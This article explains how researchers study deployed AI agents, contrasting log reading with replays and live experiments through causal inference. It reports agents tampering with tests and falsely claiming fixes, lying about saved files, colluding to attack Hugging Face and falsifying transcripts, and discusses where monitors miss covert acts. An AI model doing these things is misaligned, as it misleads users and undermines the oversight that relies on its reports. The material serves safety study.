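# Observing deployed AI behaviour versus intervening on real traffic

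## What is the difference between watching a deployed model and altering its contexts?

A deployed language model is one that a company has put into use, either in a chat product or as an agent that carries out tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Companies usually keep records of what the model received and wrote, and researchers learn from these records in two ways. In passive observation, they analyse the recorded behaviour unchanged, for instance by counting how often the model refused a request or misreported its own work. In an intervention, they change something in a real conversation or agent run, let the model respond to the changed version, and measure how its behaviour differs. The two methods answer different questions, for reasons explained by causal inference, a branch of statistics developed in medicine and the social sciences.

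Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a function that calculates dates, and adds, "Make sure all the tests pass." (Tests are short programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones.) The agent tries two repairs, but one test still fails. It then opens the test file, replaces the expected date with the wrong date that the function returns, runs the tests again and reports that it has repaired the function. Researchers who train coding agents look out for this behaviour. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists it as "test-oracle tampering", which covers changes to tests, assertions, skips and expected outputs.

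A developer can find all of this in the log, but she cannot tell from it how often the agent would do the same thing again from the same point. Perhaps it edits the test once in a hundred attempts, or perhaps it does so nearly every time two repairs have failed. She also cannot tell which feature of the situation mattered. The programmer's sentence about the tests is an obvious candidate, but the cause could also be the two failures or a more mundane detail, such as a comment in the test file that the expected values are out of date.

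*Why Did My Model Do That?* (Aditya and Gerson) starts with a more serious case, in which a lab catches its coding agent adding a bug to the code that monitors the agent. The agent might be scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden aim against its developers, or it might be confused or have made a mistake. A confused model needs a very different fix from a scheming one.

### Traffic, contexts and monitors

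Traffic means the conversations and agent runs that a deployed model handles for real users. The context is all the input the model has when it responds: the system prompt (standing instructions from the company or the developer), earlier turns, files and tool results. When the agent in the example edits the test, its context contains the programmer's request, the files it has opened and the output of the failed test runs.

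A prefix is a recorded conversation cut off just before the response that the investigator wants to study. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues make prefixes by picking user messages at random from recent traffic and keeping each conversation up to and including that message. An agent run can be cut in more places, and where the developer cuts determines which rate she measures. If she cuts right after the programmer's request, the agent has to go through the whole task again, and its first repair may well succeed this time. If she cuts after the second failed repair, she learns what the agent does once it is stuck.

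*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) defines reward hacking as an agent finding ways to pass evaluation checks without completing the intended task. The name comes from training, where a model earns reward for passing automatic checks. Standard examples are changing the tests and hardcoding, where the agent writes code that returns the expected answers without computing them. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines it by the agent's action, so modifying, deleting or narrowing a test assertion counts as hacking whatever the result, while merely reading the test files does not.

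Many changes to test files are legitimate, though. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 fixes that coding agents made to performance problems and found that 472 of them (37%) changed at least one test file. Of those, 56% added test cases, 25% modified existing ones and 19% did both; only three removed tests. A developer who searched her traffic for altered test files would mostly find agents doing what a careful programmer does.

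A person or a monitor therefore has to judge each edit. A monitor is a model or classifier that labels recorded responses as showing a given behaviour or not. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), the language model GLM-5 is the monitor for 166 edits from 42 runs that contained a hack. It receives a description of the agent's assignment and one edit at a time, and returns the mechanism (test modification, special-casing of particular inputs, none, and so on) with one sentence citing the relevant lines. Any rate an investigator reports is therefore how often responses were labelled as showing the behaviour, and Williams and colleagues warn that their own graders, though validated, may be imperfect. Interventions have the same limitation, since a monitor has to label the new responses too.

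Deception is a response that gives the user a false account of what the model did or found when the model had the true one in its context. The agent in the example changed a test, which is reward hacking, and then claimed to have repaired the function, which looks like deception. It could have changed the test and admitted it. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, separates the two behaviours. Its detectors record final responses that claim the tests pass when the visible run contains no passing test run, but they do not count such claims towards a verdict of hacking. A false claim can also be an honest error, which is hard to distinguish from deception using the text alone. *Model Incrimination* argues that behaviour alone cannot establish that a model is misaligned, because confusion can produce the same action as ill intent.

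### Four procedures

An investigator who has the log of the test-editing run can do four things, which differ in what she changes.

| Procedure | What changes | What the developer learns about the test edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the log | Nothing | That the agent made the edit in this run, and what share of all recorded runs contain one like it |
| Replay | The response, which the same model or another model draws again from the unchanged prefix | How often this agent makes the edit from this point, or how often its successor would |
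| Edited replay | One feature of the context, such as the sentence about the tests | How much that feature raises or lowers the rate of edits |
| Live experiment | What real users' models see or do, assigned at random | How a new rule against changing tests affects edits in actual use, and how users respond |

Replaying a context with the same model measures how stable the model's behaviour is. Replaying it with a different model shows how that model behaves in the same situation. Williams and colleagues used this method to forecast the behaviour of models that OpenAI had not yet released.

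To measure the effect of deleting the programmer's sentence, the developer has to compare many responses to the edited prefix with many responses to the original. Suppose that the agent edits the test in 10% of attempts from the original prefix. If she deletes the sentence, runs the agent once and sees an honest repair, she learns almost nothing, because the agent would have left the test alone nine times out of ten with the sentence still in place. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline called CHIVE that automates this comparison for real user prompts, with 30 responses to each version.

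In a live experiment, unlike a replay, the altered model does real work for users. For a random half of users, the developer might add a line to the system prompt telling the agent never to modify existing tests, then compare the two halves a week later.

### Seeing a feature and setting it

Two formulas keep these procedures apart. The first is

P(behaviour | feature)

which is the probability of the behaviour given that the feature is present. To estimate it from logs, the developer takes all the runs in which the programmer wrote the sentence about the tests and counts the share in which the agent edited a test. The second is

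P(behaviour | do(feature))

which is the probability of the behaviour when somebody sets the feature, regardless of what the user would have written. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, motivates it with symptoms and diseases: a doctor may know precisely how often the two occur together, and still have nothing in those figures to tell her whether curing the symptom would cure the disease.

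The two quantities can differ widely, as in this invented example. An agent does 2,000 runs, half on hard tasks and half on easy ones. Programmers who expect trouble tend to mention the tests, so the sentence appears in 800 of the hard runs and 200 of the easy ones. The agent edits tests in 10% of hard runs and 1% of easy runs, and the sentence has no effect on this. The 1,000 runs with the sentence therefore include 80 edits on hard tasks and 2 on easy ones, a rate of 8.2%. The 1,000 runs without it include 20 and 8, a rate of 2.8%. Judging from the logs alone, the sentence seems to nearly triple the rate of test editing. But adding the sentence to every run would result in 100 edits on hard tasks and 10 on easy ones, a rate of 5.5%, and removing it from every run would result in the same rate. Task difficulty is a confounder because it affects both what programmers write and what the agent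 does, so the sentence and the edits tend to occur together although neither causes the other.

More traffic would not help, because two million runs would give the developer the same 8.2% and 2.8% with narrower error bars. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) describes a hierarchy of questions, with seeing at the bottom and doing above it. Passive observation alone cannot answer questions about doing, "regardless of how big the data." His example is a shop owner asking what would happen if the shop doubled a price. The sales records may include periods of high prices, but the shop raised its prices at those times for some reason, and customers may have been reacting to the same circumstances. The third level, above doing, contains questions about what would have happened in a case that has already run its course, which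 is the strict sense of "counterfactual".

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians have another way of writing the same idea, which shows more clearly why causes are hard to observe. Imbens and Rubin, in *Causality*, use the example of a person with a headache who may take an aspirin. She has two potential outcomes, Y(Aspirin) and Y(No Aspirin), which are the states of her headache an hour from now with and without the tablet. The causal effect of the aspirin is the comparison of these two outcomes for the same person at the same moment. She can observe only one of them, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He wrote the effect as Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u), where u is the unit (the person or thing under study), t is the treatment and c is the control, the alternative it is compared with. In Pearl's notation, P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is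 the probability that the potential outcome under x takes the value y.

Trying again tomorrow without the aspirin does not solve the problem. Imbens and Rubin count the same person on another day as a different unit, because the headache may be milder or she may have become less sensitive to the drug.

Holland describes two ways round the difficulty. The statistical solution is to estimate an average effect rather than an individual one, by exposing some units to the treatment and others to the control and comparing the group means. The result depends heavily on how units are assigned to the groups. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, concluded that researchers should randomise whenever they can, but that carefully controlled nonrandomised data are a reasonable and necessary resort in many cases. A live experiment on traffic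 is a statistical solution. The scientific solution is to assume that the unit stays the same between trials, so that an earlier measurement can stand in for the unobserved outcome, but this assumption is seldom safe with people.

### Why language models are unusual subjects

Holland needs two assumptions to test the same unit twice. Temporal stability means that the result doesn't depend on when the trial takes place. Causal transience means that the first trial doesn't affect the second. Neither assumption holds for a patient who has taken a drug, and Pearl uses this case, in which a treated patient can't be tested again as if untreated, to show the limit of ordinary experiments.

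A language model nearly meets both assumptions by construction. Its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds, stay fixed between runs unless the developer changes them. It carries nothing over from one run to the next except what the developer feeds back into its context, and the investigator can control that. Unlike someone running a clinical trial, she can therefore restore the prefix to the moment after the second failed repair and draw a hundred responses, then delete the programmer's sentence and draw a hundred more with everything else unchanged.

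Holland's example of a unit that one can reset is a room with a light switch. Someone flicks the switch, sees the lamp come on, and concludes that the switch did it. Holland adds that he would lose confidence in this conclusion if the lamp had been going on and off for no apparent reason. Language models present a similar complication. They normally pick each word at random according to calculated probabilities, so the same context leads to different responses on different runs. The potential outcome for a prefix is therefore a rate, and the effect of the sentence is the difference between two rates. If the agent edits the test in 40 of 100 runs with the sentence and 10 of 100 without it, the estimated effect is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6.

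*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how people can be misled when they treat a single response as the whole distribution. The researchers studied four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, in a constructed scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. For each model, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and drew 100 new continuations at each sentence. Some of the original chains contain lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which anyone reading a log would take for the motive. But in continuations where the thought disappeared and did not come back, the distribution of outcomes barely changed, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale where zero means identical. Sentences in which the model drew up its plan had a larger effect. This was a test scenario, and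 the researchers varied the model's own reasoning but not the user's side, so the numbers do not carry over to a coding agent at work. Even so, a reason that a model gives in its own words in a log may have made little difference to what it did.

The reset is also incomplete. Williams and colleagues report that realistic simulation becomes difficult when tool use depends on state outside the conversation. The test-editing agent needs the repository as it stood that afternoon, with the same software packages installed. If a package is missing and every test fails, the agent faces a different problem from the one in the log. Deleting the programmer's sentence is also only one way to remove the pressure it creates, and *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that different wordings of nominally the same edit may have different effects. The replay also lacks the programmer herself, so nobody can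 notice the altered date, object, and send the agent back to work.

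## What can be learned from reading what deployed models did?

The log of the test-editing run records what the agent did with the real files of a programmer who wanted a date function repaired, while nobody was studying the agent. A replay lacks the programmer and may lack parts of her repository. One such log, once a person has checked it, is enough to refute the claim that coding agents never tamper with tests in ordinary use.

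A critic can object to a laboratory finding on the grounds that the model was responding to a contrived story, such as the blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues used, and would do nothing similar in real use. That objection does not apply to this log, because no experimenter wrote the programmer's request.

Observation can also turn up behaviour that nobody thought to test for, and other industries have long relied on it for this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) takes aviation, healthcare and industrial operations as models because their formal reporting systems collect accidents and near misses. Investigators use the data to review single cases and to analyse many cases together.

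### What a score leaves out

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a detailed argument for reading logs in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They object that most agent benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with automatic scoring, report only whether the agent passed or failed. They write: "Benchmarks tell us what the agent achieved; only logs reveal how and why." An agent that fixes a bug may have understood it or copied the fix from the project's version history. An agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code. Real use has the same problem, since the programmer in the example sees only that all her tests now pass.

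Their case study is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline customers, looks up bookings in a database and has to follow a policy document. The score, pass^5, is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task on all five of five attempts. Using runs from 13 models, the researchers began with tasks on which fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded or more capable agents did relatively worse, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. Language models then judged from the logs whether the agents' answers should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked each question by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an expected answer that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

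The doubling is weak evidence that the excluded tasks were faulty. The two averages imply that the agents scored about 1.6% on those tasks, and removing the half of a test on which every agent scores close to zero will roughly double the average, whatever the reason for the low scores. The better evidence is in the logs, where a reader can see an agent follow the policy and lose the point for it. Kirgis and colleagues later learned that another group had already found many of the same faults.

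They then looked at 13 of the sound tasks, in which the simulated customer has instructions to press for an exception to the policy. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, a difference that an airline choosing between them by score would have missed.

Kirgis and colleagues accept in theory that the solution is to build better benchmarks, but they doubt that even a rigorous designer can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. This doubt applies even more strongly to real traffic, where no designer chose the tasks.

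The quality of evidence an investigator needs depends on what she wants to show. If she wants to know whether agents ever delete databases, a few confirmed cases are enough. She can check every flagged run by hand, so her main concern is the runs her monitor misses. If she wants to know which behaviours go along with failure, she needs a monitor calibrated against human judgement. False alarms and misses can both bias a causal estimate, and Kirgis and colleagues advise against making causal claims without an experimental or pseudo-experimental design. The "why" in their slogan therefore covers only the steps by which an agent reached its result, not what caused it to take them.

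### Searching ordinary traffic for covert acts

An investigator looking for scheming in traffic first has to decide what counts as a case. If she counts only agents that pursue a hidden long-term aim, she will struggle to confirm any from transcripts alone. A broader definition covers every run in which the model acts covertly against an explicit or implied goal of its developer or user, or reasons about doing so.

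The word "covertly" limits the definition to cases where the model conceals something. Suppose the programmer had asked the agent to delete the failing test. An agent that refused and gave its reason would not count, but one that was unwilling and falsely claimed to lack permission would. An agent that secretly does something it believes is good for the user also counts, because the definition requires concealment, not ill will. A count under this definition therefore measures how often models act covertly, which may be far more often than they scheme in the strict sense.

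The search can take fairly few resources. The investigator can search the runs for terms that tend to appear when a model plans something underhand, and have a small, fast model give each run a suspicion score. She then reads the runs with the highest scores. At first most of these will probably be harmless, and she uses them to improve the scoring model's instructions. A company can start with its own employees' use of its agents, because it often already stores those runs and they raise fewer privacy problems than customers' conversations.

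OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents and, according to the technology news site IT Brief UK, ran its monitor over tens of millions of runs in five months. The monitor grades alerts by severity, and the highest level is reserved for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. No real conversation triggered that level. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered alerts of moderate severity, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them.

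Many of the 1,000 came from red-teaming, in which employees try to provoke misbehaviour. Because an experimenter wrote the prompts in those runs, an investigator would have to exclude them before using the rest to estimate the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary work.

The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor would have recognised a serious case. OpenAI has one piece of evidence that it would. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that might have escaped notice. This check is useful because employees found their cases without the monitor's help. But employees can report only what they notice, and they are least likely to notice an agent that conceals its actions well. The check is therefore better evidence that the monitor catches visible misbehaviour than that it catches covert misbehaviour.

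### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

Reading can also reveal a single event in detail. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through an internal software repository, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was not strictly traffic, because the agents were taking a test rather than working for users. But the test was meant to measure hacking skill, and collaboration between agents was not part of it.

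The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems for catastrophic risks. Two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and a copy of the message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files.

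What the investigators could learn depended on how OpenAI had picked the transcripts. For the first two visits, they had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a set can show how the attack unfolded, but it is a poor guide to how many agents on the board took part, because agents that stayed out were less likely to be included. For the third visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for contact with the main board. This let the investigators look at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and they found that over 90% quickly joined in.

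The investigators also tested how complete the larger set was. They drew 100 messages from the board at random, looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one, and concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The fuller records also showed that "PHASEONE", which the investigators had taken to be the name of a stage in a joint project, was the name of an agent.

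#### Inferring a motive

The transcripts showed that many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way and were looking for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before the investigation, had instead given the goal as stealing test solutions.

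To reach this conclusion, the investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason each agent expressed. The model tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other runs, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or other runs for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of other runs for clues about the scorer.

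The tags also describe what the agents wrote, and Macar and colleagues found that a reason in a chain of thought can have little influence on what the model goes on to do. However, the agents' behaviour gives the conclusion some support. In the day and a half before the attack, most of the activity on the board went into projects to deceive the scorer or tamper with the test, so the agents were already working towards this goal when they turned to Hugging Face.

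Other findings would have been hard to anticipate in a test. Agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would be useful to the others. One agent with access to stolen email credentials asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied, although the agents around them were hacking. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

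#### Unreliable records and unreliable readers

The investigation also showed that logs can be inaccurate. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though the falsifications it found were small in scale.

The amount of text was a larger difficulty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large part of the data while making a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

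GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the board.

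GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule this out.

This experience bears on an objection that Kirgis and colleagues try to answer, that using language models to read logs reintroduces the problems of evaluation one level up. They reply that a model can be a competent judge even if it is an unreliable agent, because looking for a specific behaviour in a given text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That is plausible for a question such as whether an agent granted an improper refund. But the Hugging Face investigators asked language models to work out what had happened across more than a thousand very long transcripts, itself a long, open-ended task. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided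 most of the errors, but no human team could have read the material in six days.

#### Experiments beside the reading

METR mentions running experiments during the visits and estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits for running the company's models. The experiments behind the findings above were analyses of the records. The investigators ran monitors over the transcripts, traced messages to their authors, and reconstructed the approximate time of each action. They checked the time reconstruction against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

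They could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, or rerun it from a point in the log, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either.

The transcripts provide only limited evidence about what caused the agents' behaviour. One agent justified continuing the attack by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This mentions two possible influences, the impossible task and the example of the other agents. METR thinks that impossible tasks drove agents to look widely for ways to cheat, and the ExploitGym researchers estimate that 30–40% of their target programs cannot be exploited as intended. The transcripts make this explanation credible, but finding out how many agents would have joined the attack with a solvable task, or with an empty message board,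 would require running them again under those conditions. The agreed scope of the investigation also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved.

### Collecting many incidents

An investigator can also gather cases from many places and look for what they have in common. Outsiders sometimes do this with transcripts that users post online. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, drawn from companies' publications and METR's own tests, in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

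The list leaves out cases from evaluations that researchers designed to elicit misbehaviour, but not every case comes from real use. METR found 18 of the cases while testing the capabilities of the companies' models. Another 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of these happened during real use. Companies that took part in the assessment shared the last two anonymously.

Each incident gets two grades, one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and one for deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Each grade has four tiers, which correspond to the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest tier the agent stays within its task, and at the highest it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ranks the incidents within each tier by how hard it would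 have been for a human to do what the agent did, or to discover the deception.

Of the 44 cases, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

This is useful to a company that does not yet monitor its agents, because simple measures would catch kinds of misbehaviour that have already occurred. It is weaker evidence that monitoring catches everything, because an agent that had erased its traces effectively would probably not have got onto the list. The Hugging Face agents were falsifying parts of their own transcripts within four months of the end of the assessment period, though only in small tests.

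The list is also unsuitable for estimating how common such behaviour is. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, but it included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which are its published reports on its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may simply have published more detail than OpenAI, so these numbers don't establish that its models misbehave seven times as often. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

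## Which incidents reach the observer, and which do not?

METR's list could include only what companies had published or shared and what METR had found in its own tests. Every collection of incidents has a similar limit. Before the test-editing run could appear in a public study, somebody would have to notice the edit, and a record of the run would have to exist. The programmer or the developer would then have to share that record, and a search or a classifier would have to pick it out from everything else that people post. The number of incidents that an outside observer counts is therefore

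reports = runs × misbehaviour rate × share of cases that get through

where the last term covers noticing, recording, sharing and picking out. The observer usually wants to know the misbehaviour rate but has only the number of reports.

Suppose that two coding agents each carry out a million runs a month and tamper with a test in 1% of them, which makes 10,000 cases each. The first agent's users are mostly independent programmers who enjoy posting odd behaviour online, and they post 1 case in 100. The second agent's users mostly work for banks with strict confidentiality rules, and they post 1 case in 1,000. The observer finds 100 cases for the first agent and 10 for the second, so the first looks ten times worse, and more data would not change that ratio. Even if the second agent tampered with tests in 5% of its runs, its users would post only 50 cases, and it would still look half as bad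 as the first.

### Deception that works leaves nothing to report

Users can report a deception only if they discover it. If an agent changes a programmer's tests so that they pass and then tells her it has fixed the function, she has no reason to complain unless she reads the changes to the test file.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected cases that users had posted on X, and its examples show how users discovered the deception. One agent was supposed to start a copy of Claude Opus but instead pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours, then confessed. Grok, xAI's chatbot, spent months inventing review queues and ticket numbers for a user's edits to an online encyclopedia, and admitted it when the user confronted it. A coding agent twice confirmed that it had saved files to disk when it had not, and the data was later lost. If the first two models had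 not confessed, or if the third user had never needed the files, these cases would probably be missing from the study.

Whether an incident reaches the observer also depends on what the product displays. In another case, Google's Gemini used stored personal information about a user and then gave a false account of where it had got it. The user could tell because the product displayed the model's chain of thought, which included its plan for the cover story. If the product had hidden the chain of thought, the user would have had no such evidence to record, and the model would have looked more honest.

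A fall in reports is hard to interpret, because a new model might deceive users less often, or just as often but more skilfully. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear cases of unfaithful reasoning, where the reasoning a model writes down differs from what produced its answer. They suggest that such cases may be too subtle for users to notice.

An organisation can sometimes notice an incident through its side effects. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one from July 2026 at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. During a test of hacking skills, the institute's security team saw unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Investigators then reviewed all 122 runs of the task and found 10 in which an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The team might have missed the incident if the agents had moved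 less data. Although this was a test rather than ordinary use, it shows why complete records are useful. The institute could work out how often the behaviour occurred, which is impossible from user reports alone because they don't include the total number of runs.

### Records and publicity

An incident that somebody notices also needs evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accepted only posts that contained an image or a link to a shared chat. They consider links more reliable, because a link opens the conversation on the company's own site and a user cannot doctor it. But coding agents usually work in a terminal or an editor, where users have no such link and take screenshots instead. A screenshot may show an agent deleting a folder but omit the instruction, two hours earlier, to free up disk space.

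Companies also decide which incidents to disclose. In one incident, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, on the technology blog Techdirt, that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before it became public. If so, an outsider counting incidents during those months would have missed one the company already knew about.

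Some public databases rely on news coverage, which seldom includes minor incidents such as an AI system altering a test and wasting a programmer's afternoon. The AI Incident Database, an archive of harms involving AI, describes its contents as representative of "public incidents" rather than of all known incidents. Many of its early entries came from a research assistant who opened relevant links in the first three pages of Google results. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that finds incidents in news articles. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the OECD's data supplier groups articles about the same event.

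What counts as one incident also varies. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* records the whole study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, which covers nearly 700 cases, as a single incident. The monitor also labels each news article automatically. All the articles listed in that entry cover the same study, but the monitor labelled one a "hazard", meaning a possible future harm, and the others an "incident".

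### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, designed their study to avoid this dependence on the news. They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain either a word associated with scheming or an expression of alarm, and include an image or a chat link. The keyword list had over 1,000 entries, most of them variations on 175 basic terms such as "exfiltrate", "gaslight" and "without asking". The expressions of alarm included "yikes" and "skynet". The search returned 3,391,950 posts.

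It also excluded a lot. It would miss the programmer's report if she described the altered test only in words, without a picture. It might also miss a complaint in Japanese about an agent, because the terms are English apart from some emoji and product names.

A fast, cheap language model, instructed to keep any doubtful posts, then screened the set and left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot in which scheming, or something related to it, is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. The evidence may still be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. The researchers told the model to choose the lower score when it was unsure. 895 posts scored 5 or more.

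Many of these posts described the same events, so the researchers merged them into 698 incidents. One case, an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts and would otherwise have made up an eighth of the total. The merging has small faults, which hardly change the total. For example, the researchers counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, although by their own description two are later reports of events already on the list and another is a round-up.

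The total covers "scheming-related" incidents, a broader category than scheming, because the researchers count a case if it shows either misalignment or covertness. Most of the cases are near the threshold: 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

The strongest case in the collection, which scored 8, was also one of the easiest to notice. An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its system prompt, which contained no instruction to do anything like this. The behaviour was alarming but hardly covert, since the post was public and the maintainer wrote about the incident himself.

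#### The check against human raters

To test whether a language model could apply the scoring rules, the researchers had two experts score 52 posts. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two experts reached 0.70 with each other. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of nine models, reached 0.77 with the experts' consensus score, which was normally the average of their two scores.

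This does not mean that the model was a better judge than the experts. An average of two people's scores contains less random error than either person's own, so it is easier to agree with. Choosing the best of nine models and reporting its result on the same 52 posts also slightly inflates that result.

The mix of posts matters more, because the researchers picked the 52 to include every behaviour they had identified, whereas only about 1 in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. The check is decent evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 applies the rules much as an expert would, but it can't be used to estimate how many of the 698 incidents an expert would accept, since that depends on how rare genuine cases are. It also doesn't cover the first screening, so the number of genuine cases lost there is unknown.

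### The fivefold rise

The study's main finding is that the number of incidents the researchers counted rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. Because people might simply have been talking more about misbehaving AI, the researchers compared this rise with two others. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to about 53,400, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3.

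They also fitted a regression to the daily counts, which showed growth of about 47% a month over the whole period. After they adjusted for the volume of both kinds of post, a clear upward trend remained, equivalent to roughly 27% a month.

More posting about AI misbehaviour does not by itself explain the rise, because if the mix of posts had stayed the same, the 65 incidents should have grown to only about 110. Chance is not a credible explanation either, since the p-value for the rise is around five in a trillion. A change of scorer cannot account for it because Claude Opus 4.6 scored all the posts.

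Growth in the use of agents remains a possible explanation. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a factor of about 2.9 to explain. If people ran agents 2.9 times as much in the last month as in the first, and the agents misbehaved at a constant rate, the result would be the same. The number of screened posts is a poor guide to agent use, because more than 99% of these posts scored below 5, and people can complain about a chatbot's lies or pass on a frightening story without running an agent.

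Agent use probably grew quickly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list nine releases of agentic products during the period. One is OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, which they date to November 2025. Their first month of data ended on 12 November, so few people could have posted about OpenClaw by then. Yet it was involved in both the email deletion with 112 posts and the matplotlib case.

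People may also have begun to give agents riskier work. Common Dreams, a news site, quotes an expert who expects "hyperbolic marketing" to encourage this. An unchanged model would cause more incidents per run if more of its runs involved a live database or someone's inbox. After a widely shared story about deleted emails, users may also be quicker to take a screenshot when their own agent does something strange, which would raise the number of well-documented cases faster than the number of complaints.

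For some purposes, the cause of a rise in incidents does not matter. If five times as many inboxes are deleted, the damage is five times as great, whether agents have become worse or more people are using them. But a developer who wants to know whether her new model misbehaves more often than the old one needs a rate, which requires knowing the number of runs in which each model could have misbehaved. Companies have this number for their own products, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot provide it.

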